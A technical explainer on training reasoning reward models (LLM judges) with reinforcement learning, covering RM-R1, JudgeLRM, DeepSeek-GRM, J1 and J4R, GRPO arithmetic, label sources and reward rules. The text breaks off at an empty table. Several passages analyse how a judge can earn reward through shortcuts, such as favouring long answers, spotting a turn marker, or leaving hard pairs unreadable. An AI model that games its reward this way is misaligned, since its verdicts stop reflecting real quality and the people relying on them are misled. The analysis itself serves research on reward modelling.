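# Reasoning Reward Models Trained with Reinforcement Learning

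## What is a reasoning reward model, and how does reinforcement learning train one?

A reward model rates a language model's answers. During training, the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Afterwards, the reward model can pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. A reasoning reward model is itself a language model, and it writes out its reasoning about the answers before giving a verdict. In spring 2025, several research groups began training such models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that received higher rewards. Here the task is judging answers, and the model receives a reward when its verdict matches a label the trainers already have.

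### Scalar reward models

Rating answers takes a model because most requests have no answer that a script could check. A script can check a sum against the known result, but it cannot be used to judge which of two condolence letters is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a reward model for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Every ranking yields a set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. The reward model started as a copy of a language model. The team removed its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and trained the network to output a single number for a prompt and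 an answer. The team then used that number as the reward when training InstructGPT.

A network of this kind is a scalar reward model. The contractors never supplied the number, only their preferences, so training needs a rule that connects the two. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual one, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

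$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r_\phi$ the reward model with its adjustable weights $\phi$. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of this probability over the data set $\mathcal D$ of preference pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

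If both answers get the same score, the model gives the preferred one a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A two-point lead for the preferred answer raises the probability to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13, while a two-point lead for the other answer raises the loss to 2.13. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore change its weights the most. Adding ten to every score would not change the loss, which depends only on the difference between scores, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves. They shifted the scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

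Such labels are quite noisy. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. When the researchers trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of the labellers, the models predicted 72.4% of those labellers' choices and 69.6% of the remaining fifth's. Even a very good rater can't get close to 100% accuracy on such data.

### Judges that write before they rate

A judge keeps the language model's final layer, which a scalar reward model gives up, so it can still generate text. It reads the prompt and the answers, writes about them, and ends with a verdict or scores that a program extracts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists three complaints about scalar models: a bare number gives no reasons, retraining a language model to emit scores can distort what it learned before and make it worse on unfamiliar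 material, and the model's ability to write goes unused. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a scalar model returns the same number every time, so running it again adds nothing, whereas a judge can produce a new judgment on each run and developers can put the verdicts to a vote.

Judges that write out their reasoning use more compute than scalar models. A scalar model needs one pass through the network for each answer, while a judge may need to generate thousands of tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write) for one comparison. The written reasoning also doesn't prove that the verdict is based on it.

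Judges can be pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise judge compares two answers in one prompt and names the better one. This form is more common, but it can't rate an answer on its own. A pointwise judge gives each answer its own score. Liu and colleagues built a judge that takes several answers in one prompt and scores each from 1 to 10, so the same format works for any number of answers.

Before 2025, developers obtained judges in simpler ways. They could prompt an ordinary chat model to compare two answers and explain itself, which is called LLM-as-a-judge and involves no training. In Self-Taught Evaluators, a method from 2024, the judge writes several judgments on pairs with a known label and trains only on those with the right verdict. EvalPlanner, from early 2025, also learned from judgments with the wrong verdict. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two outputs for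 the same input and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. EvalPlanner went through two rounds of DPO, each on judgments collected beforehand, according to *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, describes such methods in a single framework. Each method raises or lowers the probability of certain texts, and the methods differ in where the texts come from and how strongly each one counts. Supervised training on filtered outputs gives every correct output the same weight and ignores wrong ones. Reinforcement learning samples its texts from the current model and gives wrong outputs a negative weight. In the report's experiments with a small model on two mathematics benchmarks, training on fresh samples worked better than training on samples from the starting model, with the difference appearing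 late in training. Negative weights improved results further. These experiments tested only problem solving. Within about two months, four groups set out to test whether judging benefits in the same way.

- Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, a project of the National University of Singapore from April 2025, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning alone.
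- Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI and Tsinghua University, presented DeepSeek-GRM in the same month; it starts from Google's Gemma-2-27B.
- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, followed in May with judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters, some built on Qwen2.5 and some on versions of it that had already learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1.
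- Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta released J1, also in May, on the basis of the company's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

### The training loop

In the usual account of reinforcement learning for language models, a reward model supplies the reward that another model, the policy, learns from. When developers train a judge with reinforcement learning, the judge is the policy. Its reward comes from comparing its verdict with a label, which requires no other model.

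An example from Chen and colleagues' *RM-R1* illustrates a single training step. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, including "vision loss" and red or yellow skin lesions, which the trained judge criticises as not typical of the disease. Answer B, labelled as the better answer, lists seven symptoms, explains each one, and advises the reader to see a doctor.

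The judge receives the question and both answers in one prompt, with instructions to evaluate them and end with a single letter between two fixed markers. It then writes several judgments of the same pair, which differ in their reasoning and verdicts because each token is drawn at random from the judge's probabilities. RM-R1 used seven judgments per prompt and 1,024 prompts per batch, or more than 7,000 judgments per batch. A program compares the letter between the markers with the label. In J1, the basic reward is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss; RM-R1 gives +1 and −1.

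Chen and colleagues state the aim of RM-R1's training as follows:

$$\max_{r_\theta}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y_a,y_b,l)\sim\mathcal D,\ j\sim r_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_a,y_b)}\big[\mathcal R(x,j)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(r_\theta\,\|\,r_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The judge $r_\theta$ takes a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_a$ and $y_b$, and writes a judgment $j$. The reward $\mathcal R$ depends on whether the verdict in $j$ matches the label $l$. The first term is the average reward over the data set, so maximising it maximises the share of correct verdicts. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the judge close to $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model that training started from.

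Ordinary supervised training cannot maximise the first term directly, because the label specifies only the final letter, not the reasoning that should come before it. Reinforcement learning instead samples different lines of reasoning and adjusts their probabilities based on the reward each one receives.

### From rewards to updates

All four systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. A reward of 1 says little on its own. On an easy pair nearly every judgment earns it, while on a hard pair it may be a rare success. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward that the policy can expect for a prompt, and compare the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each output with the others in its group. For $G$ judgments of the same pair with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of judgment $i$ is

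$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes a judgment more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods use, because GRPO evaluates each output only against the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per prompt.

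Suppose the judge writes eight judgments of the sickle-cell pair and six of them end with B, the labelled answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each of the six correct judgments gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each of the two wrong ones gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. The rewards of +1 and −1 in RM-R1 give a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.866, but the advantages are the same because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

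The split within the group decides how hard each judgment pushes:

| Correct judgments out of eight | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

A single correct verdict on a hard pair counts for a lot, and so does a single wrong verdict on an easy one. The top and bottom rows are the ones that matter for choosing training data. When all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and Chen and colleagues add a small constant to it in JudgeLRM's formula so that the result is zero rather than undefined. The judge then learns nothing from the pair, although the pair takes as much computation as any other.

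Unanimous groups become more common as training succeeds. If a judge has a 0.75 probability of getting a pair right on each try, about 10% of groups of eight are unanimous. At 0.95, about two-thirds are. If a pair is too hard for the judge, there is no correct judgment to reinforce, because GRPO can only increase the frequency of judgments the judge already makes occasionally. Consistent with this, *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning in mathematics improved the answer that a majority of samples agreed on but did not change how often at least one sample was correct.

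To turn advantages into new weights, GRPO maximises the following expression, here in RM-R1's notation, where $|j_i|$ is the number of tokens in judgment $i$:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|j_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|j_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the judge now gives to token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the judgment. The ratio starts at 1. RM-R1 splits each batch into mini-batches of 128 prompts, so the weights change several times before the judge writes new judgments, and the ratio moves away from 1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, RM-R1's setting, the clip function removes any further gain once a token's probability has risen by a fifth in a correct judgment or fallen by a fifth in a wrong one. The factor $1/|j_i|$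 divides each token's contribution by the judgment's length, so each token in a wrong judgment of 1,000 tokens is penalized only a fifth as much as each token in a wrong judgment of 200.

### The penalty for straying

The last term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token. The penalty for each token is $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current one. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For example, if the starting model gives a token a probability of 0.25 and the current model gives it 0.5, the penalty is 0.19.

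Ouyang and colleagues used a similar penalty in InstructGPT because a language model trained too long against an imperfect reward model learns to exploit the imperfections. They subtracted the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it in the loss, so it doesn't change the advantages in the worked example. When a group is unanimous, only the penalty affects the judge, pulling it back towards its starting point.

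When a judge is in training, the reward comes from fixed labels, and the main concern becomes the format of its output, because a verdict is unusable if it isn't between the markers. Liu and colleagues raised the weight of the KL penalty for DeepSeek-GRM to preserve the format and avoid severe biases, and used no reward for correct formatting. RM-R1 instead used a low weight, setting $\beta$ to 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The starting model also varies. In RM-R1 it is the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, which may be an off-the-shelf model or one already trained on written judgments.

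### The verdict alone earns the reward

The reward is based on the final verdict, which is a single letter or a pair of scores. In JudgeLRM, it also depends on the format of the output. GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage, so training makes all the reasoning tokens more or less likely together, depending on that reward.

Of the six judgments that chose B, one may be based on the fact that vision loss does not belong on A's list, another on B's length, and a third on a statement that B never made. All three get +0.58 on every token. A seventh judgment that identifies the faulty symptoms but mistakenly names A gets −1.73 on every token, including those in its correct sentences.

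The method is meant to average out such accidents. A reasoning habit that has no bearing on the verdict appears at similar rates in correct and incorrect judgments, so its positive and negative advantages cancel over thousands of pairs. A habit that makes the right verdict more likely appears more often in correct judgments, so training reinforces it. But training can also reinforce any other habit that correlates with the label, such as favoring long answers when the preferred answers tend to be long. And because there are only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses at random still earns the reward half the time.

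*DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer-grained scheme, in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning and a token's advantage is the sum of the scores of the steps that follow. Using this scheme to train a judge would require a way to tell good steps in a judgment from bad ones. The four founding systems do not score individual steps.

### Benchmarks and the score for guessing

Researchers test most of these judges on five datasets of labelled answers. The dataset sizes come from *RM-R1* (Chen and colleagues) and *J1* (Whitehouse and colleagues), and the scores for guessing follow from the number of options.

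| Benchmark | Contents | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | About 3,000 pairs: chat, hard chat, safety, reasoning | 50% |
| RM-Bench | About 1,300 items on chat, safety, mathematics and code, each at three levels of difficulty; tests whether a judge notices small errors and resists style | 50% |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 real-world scenarios, as pairs and as a choice of the best among several answers | 50% on pairs; 1 in N among N answers |
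| PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) | 10,200 pairs with votes by users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena (Preference); 12,700 pairs from tests with checkable answers (Correctness) | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 difficult pairs written by GPT-4o: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code | 50% in one order; 25% if both orders must be right |

The chance level for an overall RMB score is below 50% because the score combines pairs with choices among several answers. It is even lower for a pairwise judge that must identify the best answer by comparing it separately with each rival. With three rivals, random guessing succeeds one time in eight.

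On JudgeBench, Whitehouse and colleagues report position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that guesses at random scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0%. A score of 40% is therefore well above chance, though on RewardBench it would be worse than guessing. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so at an accuracy of 60% the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the 12,700 pairs in PPE Correctness. A lead of two or three points between two judges on JudgeBench could easily be due to chance.

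## Where do the labels for training a judge come from?

Training rewards a judge for matching a label, so the judge learns to predict whatever the labels measure, which may be people's preferences between answers or another language model's ratings. Trainers can also create labels without relying on anyone's opinion, either by using a program to compare a solution's final answer with the known one or by deliberately producing a bad answer and marking it as the worse of the two.

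The four systems from spring 2025 draw on these sources in different proportions. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a fifth recipe, used at Salesforce AI Research to train a judge of reasoning problems with a variant of GRPO.

| System | Examples for reinforcement learning | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 64,000 pairs, or about 72,000 for versions without a warm start | Public preference collections for chat, safety, mathematics and code |
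| JudgeLRM | 100,000 pairs | GPT-4's scores |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 237,000 examples | Preference data and rated answers, with one or more answers per prompt |
| J1 | 22,000 pairs | Known solutions (5,000) and altered instructions (17,000) |
| J4R | About 10,000 pairs | Known answers to mathematics and logic questions |

DeepSeek-GRM also went through supervised fine-tuning on a larger set first. Whitehouse and colleagues describe that set as 1.27 million examples of judge data, but Liu and colleagues write that they mixed general instruction data with the judgments.

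### Preference collections and GPT-4's scores

Most of RM-R1's pairs come from Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a public compilation of preference data. Chen and colleagues kept about 54,000 of its pairs and added 8,000 pairs of code samples and the 10,000 pairs of Math-DPO-10K. Going by the sizes they list, 66% of the combined pairs concern reasoning (mainly mathematics and code), 25% chat and 9% safety. Nearly half of the chat pairs come from a collection aimed at length bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers.

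Only some of the labels RM-R1 learned to predict reflect human taste. For the code pairs, for instance, a model was given working code and inserted bugs on purpose, so the label depends on which version has the bug. Comments about the errors were removed because they would have revealed the label.

JudgeLRM trains on data from an earlier project, JudgeLM, in which GPT-4 scored the answers. Such scores are easy to collect in bulk, and they show how much better one answer was rated than the other. But the judge is also trained to reproduce any consistent error in GPT-4's scores. If GPT-4 overrates confident answers, a judge earns more reward by overrating them too, and a test that used more GPT-4 labels would count this as accuracy.

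A test against human labels can expose the problem, and Chen and colleagues ran one for JudgeLRM. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model raised its agreement with GPT-4 on JudgeLM's test set from 76.9% to 83.7%, and its agreement with human labels on PandaLM, a test set of about 1,000 comparisons, from 64.0% to 78.3%. So the gains from training on GPT-4's scores did carry over to human judgments. GPT-4 itself reaches only 66.5% on PandaLM, which would make JudgeLRM the better judge, but that figure comes from an earlier paper and the set-up may have differed.

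### Pairs with a checkable answer

The 5,000 verifiable pairs in J1 come from MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers. A language model writes solutions to each problem, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. A solution with a wrong answer becomes the rejected half of a pair, and a better solution becomes the other half. Xu and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They had three models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, write 20 solutions each to questions from MATH and from ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reading, and paired right answers with wrong ones.

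One pair from the benchmark that Xu and colleagues built in this way gives an idea of the task. The problem asks for the sum of all bases $b>9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base $b$ these numbers are $b+7$ and $9b+7$. Both solutions set $9b+7=k(b+7)$, rearrange it to

$$b=\frac{7(k-1)}{9-k},$$

and try one value of $k$ after another. Answer A finds $b=21$ at $k=7$, stops there, and reports 21. Answer B goes on to $k=8$, finds $b=49$ as well, and reports 21 + 49 = 70, which is correct. The two texts are alike in style and in nearly every line of algebra. The trained J4R judge picked B and pointed out the base that A had missed.

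A judge can get such a pair right by reading both solutions until it finds the flaw, or by solving the problem itself and checking only the two final numbers against its answer. Both methods earn the same reward. A judge that uses the second method will do well on problems it can solve and may be close to guessing on the others.

The label also depends only on the final answer, and a right answer may rest on bad reasoning. This happens most easily with multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model knows the answer to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. It will answer 40% + 15% = 55% correctly, and more than a quarter of its correct answers (15 out of 55) will be lucky guesses. If a lucky guess is paired with a careful solution that has a mistake in its last line, the judge has to prefer the guess to match the label. That is fine if the judge only has to find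 correct results, but it's poor training for criticising an argument. Training a judge to assess individual steps requires labels for those steps.

### Answers to an altered instruction

Most chat requests have no known answer to compare with. For these, Whitehouse and colleagues use a trick from Self-Taught Evaluators, applied to 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. An invented example shows the steps:

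1. A user has asked: "Write a short email asking my landlord to repair the kitchen tap."
2. A language model writes a "noisy" version of the instruction, such as "Write a short email asking my landlord to extend the lease."
3. A language model answers the altered instruction and produces a polite, well-written email about the lease.
4. The judge sees the original instruction with two emails, one about the tap and one about the lease. The label says that the email about the tap is better.

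Nobody has to compare the two emails, so the method can produce thousands of labels at little cost. The labels should also be fairly reliable, since an answer to a different request is rarely the better one.

The weakness is that the judge may only need to check relevance. In the example, it could find the right email by searching for the word "tap", without weighing tone, clarity or tact. How much the judge learns from a pair depends on how far the altered instruction differs from the original. Changing only "short" to "detailed" makes the judge check a specific requirement, but if the subject changes, almost any model can identify the wrong answer. None of these pairs cover the most common situation in practice, in which both answers address the request and one does it somewhat better.

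J1's results fit this concern, at least for the larger model. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on PPE's checkable pairs from 65.7% to 72.9%. On FollowBenchEval, 205 pairs that test whether an answer meets several stated constraints, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 69.3%, counting a pair as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders. Its agreement with Chatbot Arena users' votes rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%, although more than three-quarters of the training pairs came from chat. The judge apparently got better at checking an answer against a request or a fact, but hardly better at predicting which of two acceptable answers people like. The 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with users' votes rose more, from 56.4% to 60.3%, but it started much lower.

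The verifiable pairs had a clearer effect. Within PPE's checkable part, the larger judge gained 12.9 points on mathematics, the one subject for which it had trained on verifiable pairs. The skill partly carried over to the other four tests, which cover general knowledge, science, code and instruction-following, where the judge gained between 4.7 and 6.9 points.

### Giveaways in the data

Some features of a data set predict the label but have nothing to do with quality. RM-R1 reports a blatant case in the Skywork collection. In every pair from the magpie_ultra source, only the rejected answer contained a formatting marker that opens a new turn in a chat. The preferred answers were also typically a single turn long, while the rejected ones ran over several turns. A judge could have earned full reward on these pairs by looking for the marker.

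The source, mostly mathematics and code, made up about 30% of the collection, and Chen and colleagues dropped all of it. If they had kept it, the judge would have learned a rule that is useless outside the data set. Once the judge applied that rule every time, the source's pairs would have produced only unanimous groups.

That giveaway was easy to remove because it was a fixed string of characters. Length is harder to deal with because correct solutions may tend to be longer or shorter than incorrect ones without any single pair looking suspicious. When Xu and colleagues built their benchmark, they paired the right and wrong answers to each question that were closest in length. They do not report doing this for their training set.

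### Filtering by difficulty

The judge learns nothing from unanimous groups, so trainers can save computation by removing pairs that are too easy or too hard. They have done so at different points.

Liu and colleagues filter the data for DeepSeek-GRM's supervised stage by having a model judge each example several times and discarding every judgment that contradicts the label. If all the judgments of an example are correct, they discard the example as too easy. For examples the model rarely gets right, they can reveal in the prompt which answer is best and ask for another judgment, which they call hinted sampling. This yields correct verdicts on hard examples, but they noticed that the model sometimes took shortcuts in its written critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The hint reduces the reasoning needed to reach the verdict. They take these shortcuts as a reason for adding reinforcement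 learning, in which the judge has to reach the verdict without the hint.

J4R filters the questions, removing those that the answering models always got right or always got wrong. These questions couldn't be used anyway, because each pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer. But the filter also selects questions of medium difficulty, and Xu and colleagues expect that questions that are hard to answer are also hard to judge.

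How often the answering model gets a question right is only a rough guide to how difficult the judge will find a pair of its answers. The model may fail a question half the time, but if a wrong answer contains an obvious blunder, the pair is easy to judge. DeepSeek-GRM's filter measures the difficulty of judging directly, but it needs several judgments of every example before training starts. It also measures difficulty only for the judge as it was before training. A pair that the judge gets right three times out of four at the start may be one it always gets right halfway through training, and a filter applied once can't remove it then.

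### Wrong and contestable labels

Some labels are wrong, and others record one side of a reasonable disagreement. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. A simple model turns this into a limit on accuracy. Suppose that every pair has a majority view, and that each contractor independently shares it with probability $q$. Two contractors agree if both share it or if neither does:

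$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.726\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx 0.84.$$

A judge that always chose the majority's label would then match a single contractor's label in 84% of cases. Some pairs are surely more contested than others, which makes the limit lower than 84%.

Scores on the Chatbot Arena votes seem close to such a limit. Among the models that Whitehouse and colleagues list, the highest agreement with the votes is 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, reaches 68.0% on the votes and 76.5% on the checkable pairs. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with no training as a judge, gets 65.9% on the votes. Disagreement among voters would explain why such different models score so similarly, though the models may also make the same mistakes.

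Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is flipped at random, a judge whose true accuracy is $a$ matches the label with probability

$$a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,a.$$

If one label in five is flipped at random, a perfect judge scores 80%, and each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.6 points to the measured score. Better judging still earns more reward on average, so enough data can make up for the noise. Systematic errors don't average out. If hurried annotators often prefer the longer answer, training rewards the judge for preferring it too.

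A wrong label on a pair rewards the judgments that pick the worse answer and penalizes those that pick the better one. If six of eight judgments pick the better answer, a wrong label gives those six an advantage of −0.58 each and the two mistaken ones +1.73 each. If seven are right, the single mistaken judgment gets +2.65. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero, so a wrong label does no harm when the judge is already sure of the better answer.

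Filtering by difficulty can undo that protection. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, 50, spread evenly, have the wrong label. The judge always finds the truly better answer in 700 pairs and gives mixed verdicts on the rest. Of the 700, it matches the label on 665 and contradicts it on the 35 that are mislabelled. A filter that removes only the pairs on which the judge always matches the label leaves 335 pairs, and the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 15%. If the filter also removes the pairs on which the judge always contradicts the label, 300 pairs remain and the share falls back to 5%. The second filter removes little that GRPO could use, because groups whose verdicts all contradict the label provide no training signal at that stage either.

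Training on contested pairs pushes the judge towards always naming the answer that most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. A judge that always names A matches 60% of their labels, while one that names A only 60% of the time matches 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. As the judge moves towards always naming A, its verdict no longer shows how close the decision was. By contrast, the Bradley-Terry loss of a scalar reward model is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is 60%, so a small difference between two scores can indicate a close call. A judge that makes a good case for B is also penalised whenever the label happens to be A, even though 40% of people prefer B.

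When Chen and colleagues prepared the warm start for RM-R1, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the just under 9,000 pairs they had selected. It disagreed with the labels on about 25% of them, mostly on harder chat prompts. The team treated every disagreement as Claude's mistake and had OpenAI's o3 write reasoning that led to the labeled verdict. Many probably were mistakes, but reasonable people also disagree about hard chat prompts, and wherever the label was wrong, o3 had to argue for the worse answer. DeepSeek-GRM's hinted sampling carries the same risk.

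Even an answer key can be disputed. One question in Xu and colleagues' benchmark describes two friends travelling in Europe, one of whom proposes going to London to visit his uncle. The next sentence is "He has not seen members of his family for a while," and the question is who "he" refers to. One answer is that this is ambiguous, and the other is that "he" is one of the friends. The benchmark's method requires one correct and one incorrect answer, but the paper's appendix labels both "Correct". The J4R judge chose the first answer but called the second "a valid interpretation but not the only one".

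### More data or better data?

Whitehouse and colleagues attribute part of J1's lead over DeepSeek-GRM to their synthetic pairs. The 70-billion-parameter J1 scores 69.6% on PPE overall, against 62.2% for DeepSeek-GRM, which used more than ten times as many examples for reinforcement learning. But J1 started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already scored 65.8% before this training, while DeepSeek-GRM started from a model with 27 billion parameters. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the data from that of the starting model.

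RM-R1 includes a cleaner test of data quantity, although it used supervised training. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output the verdict directly, once on about 9,000 pairs and once on the full set of about 72,000. Using eight times as much data raised the average over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB by less than a point, from 76.6% to 77.4%, and slightly lowered the score on RMB. Reinforcement learning may make better use of additional pairs, since the judge writes new reasoning for each one, but this experiment doesn't test that.

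The kind of data can matter more than the amount, and its effect depends on the starting model. Xu and colleagues trained J4R only on mathematics and logic, then tested it on other material. When they started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.5% on pairs about helpfulness and safety, from 50.8% to 62.7% on long answers to open questions, and from 51.8% to 60.8% on summaries. When they started from CompassJudger-7B, which other developers had already trained as a judge, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on helpfulness and safety and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers, and rose only on summaries, from 64.2% to 66.9%. The weaker model's gains may come partly from J4R's method, which also trains the judge to give the same verdict whichever answer comes first. The stronger model's losses suggest that a judge trained only on checkable pairs can lose some of what it had learned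 about judging chat.

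## What exactly is the judge rewarded for?

GRPO requires a numerical reward for every judgment, so trainers have to choose a rule for computing it from the verdict and the label. Each of the four founding systems uses a different rule. Two of the rules look different but train the judge in the same way. JudgeLRM's rule changes what the judge learns once it can already pick the better answer.

### Rules that check only which answer wins

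RM-R1 gives a reward of +1 for a verdict that matches the label and −1 for anything else, while J1 gives 1 or 0. J1 also comes in versions that output scores from 0 to 10. When the judge sees both answers in one prompt, it gets a reward of 1 if it scores the better answer higher. The pointwise version sees one answer at a time, but a preference label only compares two answers, so J1 compares the two separate scores and gives a reward of 1 if their order matches the label. Another variant gives a reward only if the judge is right in both orders of the answers.

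DeepSeek-GRM's rule works for any number of answers. If the judge gives scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$ and the label says that answer $b$ is the best, the reward is

$$\mathcal R_{\text{GRM}}=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }n\ge 2\text{ and }S_b>S_i\text{ for every }i\ne b\\+1&\text{if }n=1\text{ and }S_1\text{ equals the label}\\-1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When a prompt comes with several answers, the judge earns +1 if it scores the best one strictly higher than all the others, and −1 if it doesn't. If the third of four answers is the best, scores of 6, 7, 8 and 7 earn +1, but scores of 6, 7, 8 and 8 earn −1. The order of the other three doesn't matter. A judge that gave random whole-number scores from 1 to 10 would earn +1 on 45% of pairs and 20% of sets of four, slightly less often than if it picked one answer at random. The examples with only one answer come from questions with a known solution.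 Liu and colleagues labeled these answers 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect.

These rules ignore how far apart the judge's two scores are, so scores of 9 and 8 earn the same reward as scores of 9 and 2. They also ignore the judge's reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) says this lets judges guess the right verdict without a sound critique.

### Why +1/−1 and 1/0 give the same training

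The sickle-cell example gave the same advantages under both rules. This happens in every group, because RM-R1's reward is $r'=2r-1$, where $r$ is J1's. If J1's rewards in a group have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$\hat A_i'=\frac{(2r_i-1)-(2\bar r-1)}{2s}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}=\hat A_i$$

Any two reward values would train the same judge, as long as right verdicts get the higher one. For example, rewarding right verdicts with 10 and wrong ones with −3 would have the same effect as using 1 and 0. Penalising mistakes therefore adds nothing, since with 1 and 0 a wrong verdict already has a negative advantage in a group that contains both right and wrong verdicts.

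One of the two ways to break the equivalence is to skip the division by the standard deviation. The +1/−1 rule then doubles every advantage, which halves the relative weight of the KL penalty.

Sometimes the program can't extract a verdict from the judge's output. J1 gives these outputs a reward of 0, the same as a wrong verdict. If a trainer lowers the reward for wrong verdicts to −1 but leaves unreadable outputs at 0, the judge learns to leave hard pairs undecided. Suppose that, of the five judgments J1 samples for a prompt, four are wrong and one is unreadable. J1's rule gives all five an advantage of zero, while the altered rule gives the unreadable one +2.0 and each wrong one −0.5. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM avoid this problem because they give −1 to every output that doesn't earn +1.

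### JudgeLRM's four terms

JudgeLRM's reward compares the judge's two scores, each from 1 to 10, with GPT-4's. Chen and colleagues add up four terms:

$$r=\mathcal R_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{relation}}+r_{\text{absolute}}+r_{\text{confidence}}$$

| Term | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1.0 | All markers are present and in order |
| | −0.5 | The scores are outside the range 1 to 10 |
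| | −1.0 | Severe formatting errors |
| Relation | 2.0 | Same winner as in the label, or a tie in both |
| | −1.5 | Otherwise |
| Absolute | 1.0 | Both scores equal the label's |
| | 0.6 | Relation is right and the two scores are off by 2 points or less in total |
| | 0 | Otherwise |
| Confidence | 0.2 | Relation is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as the label's |
| | 0 | Otherwise |

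If GPT-4 gave the two answers 8 and 5, four well-formatted predictions earn the following:

| Predicted scores | Format | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
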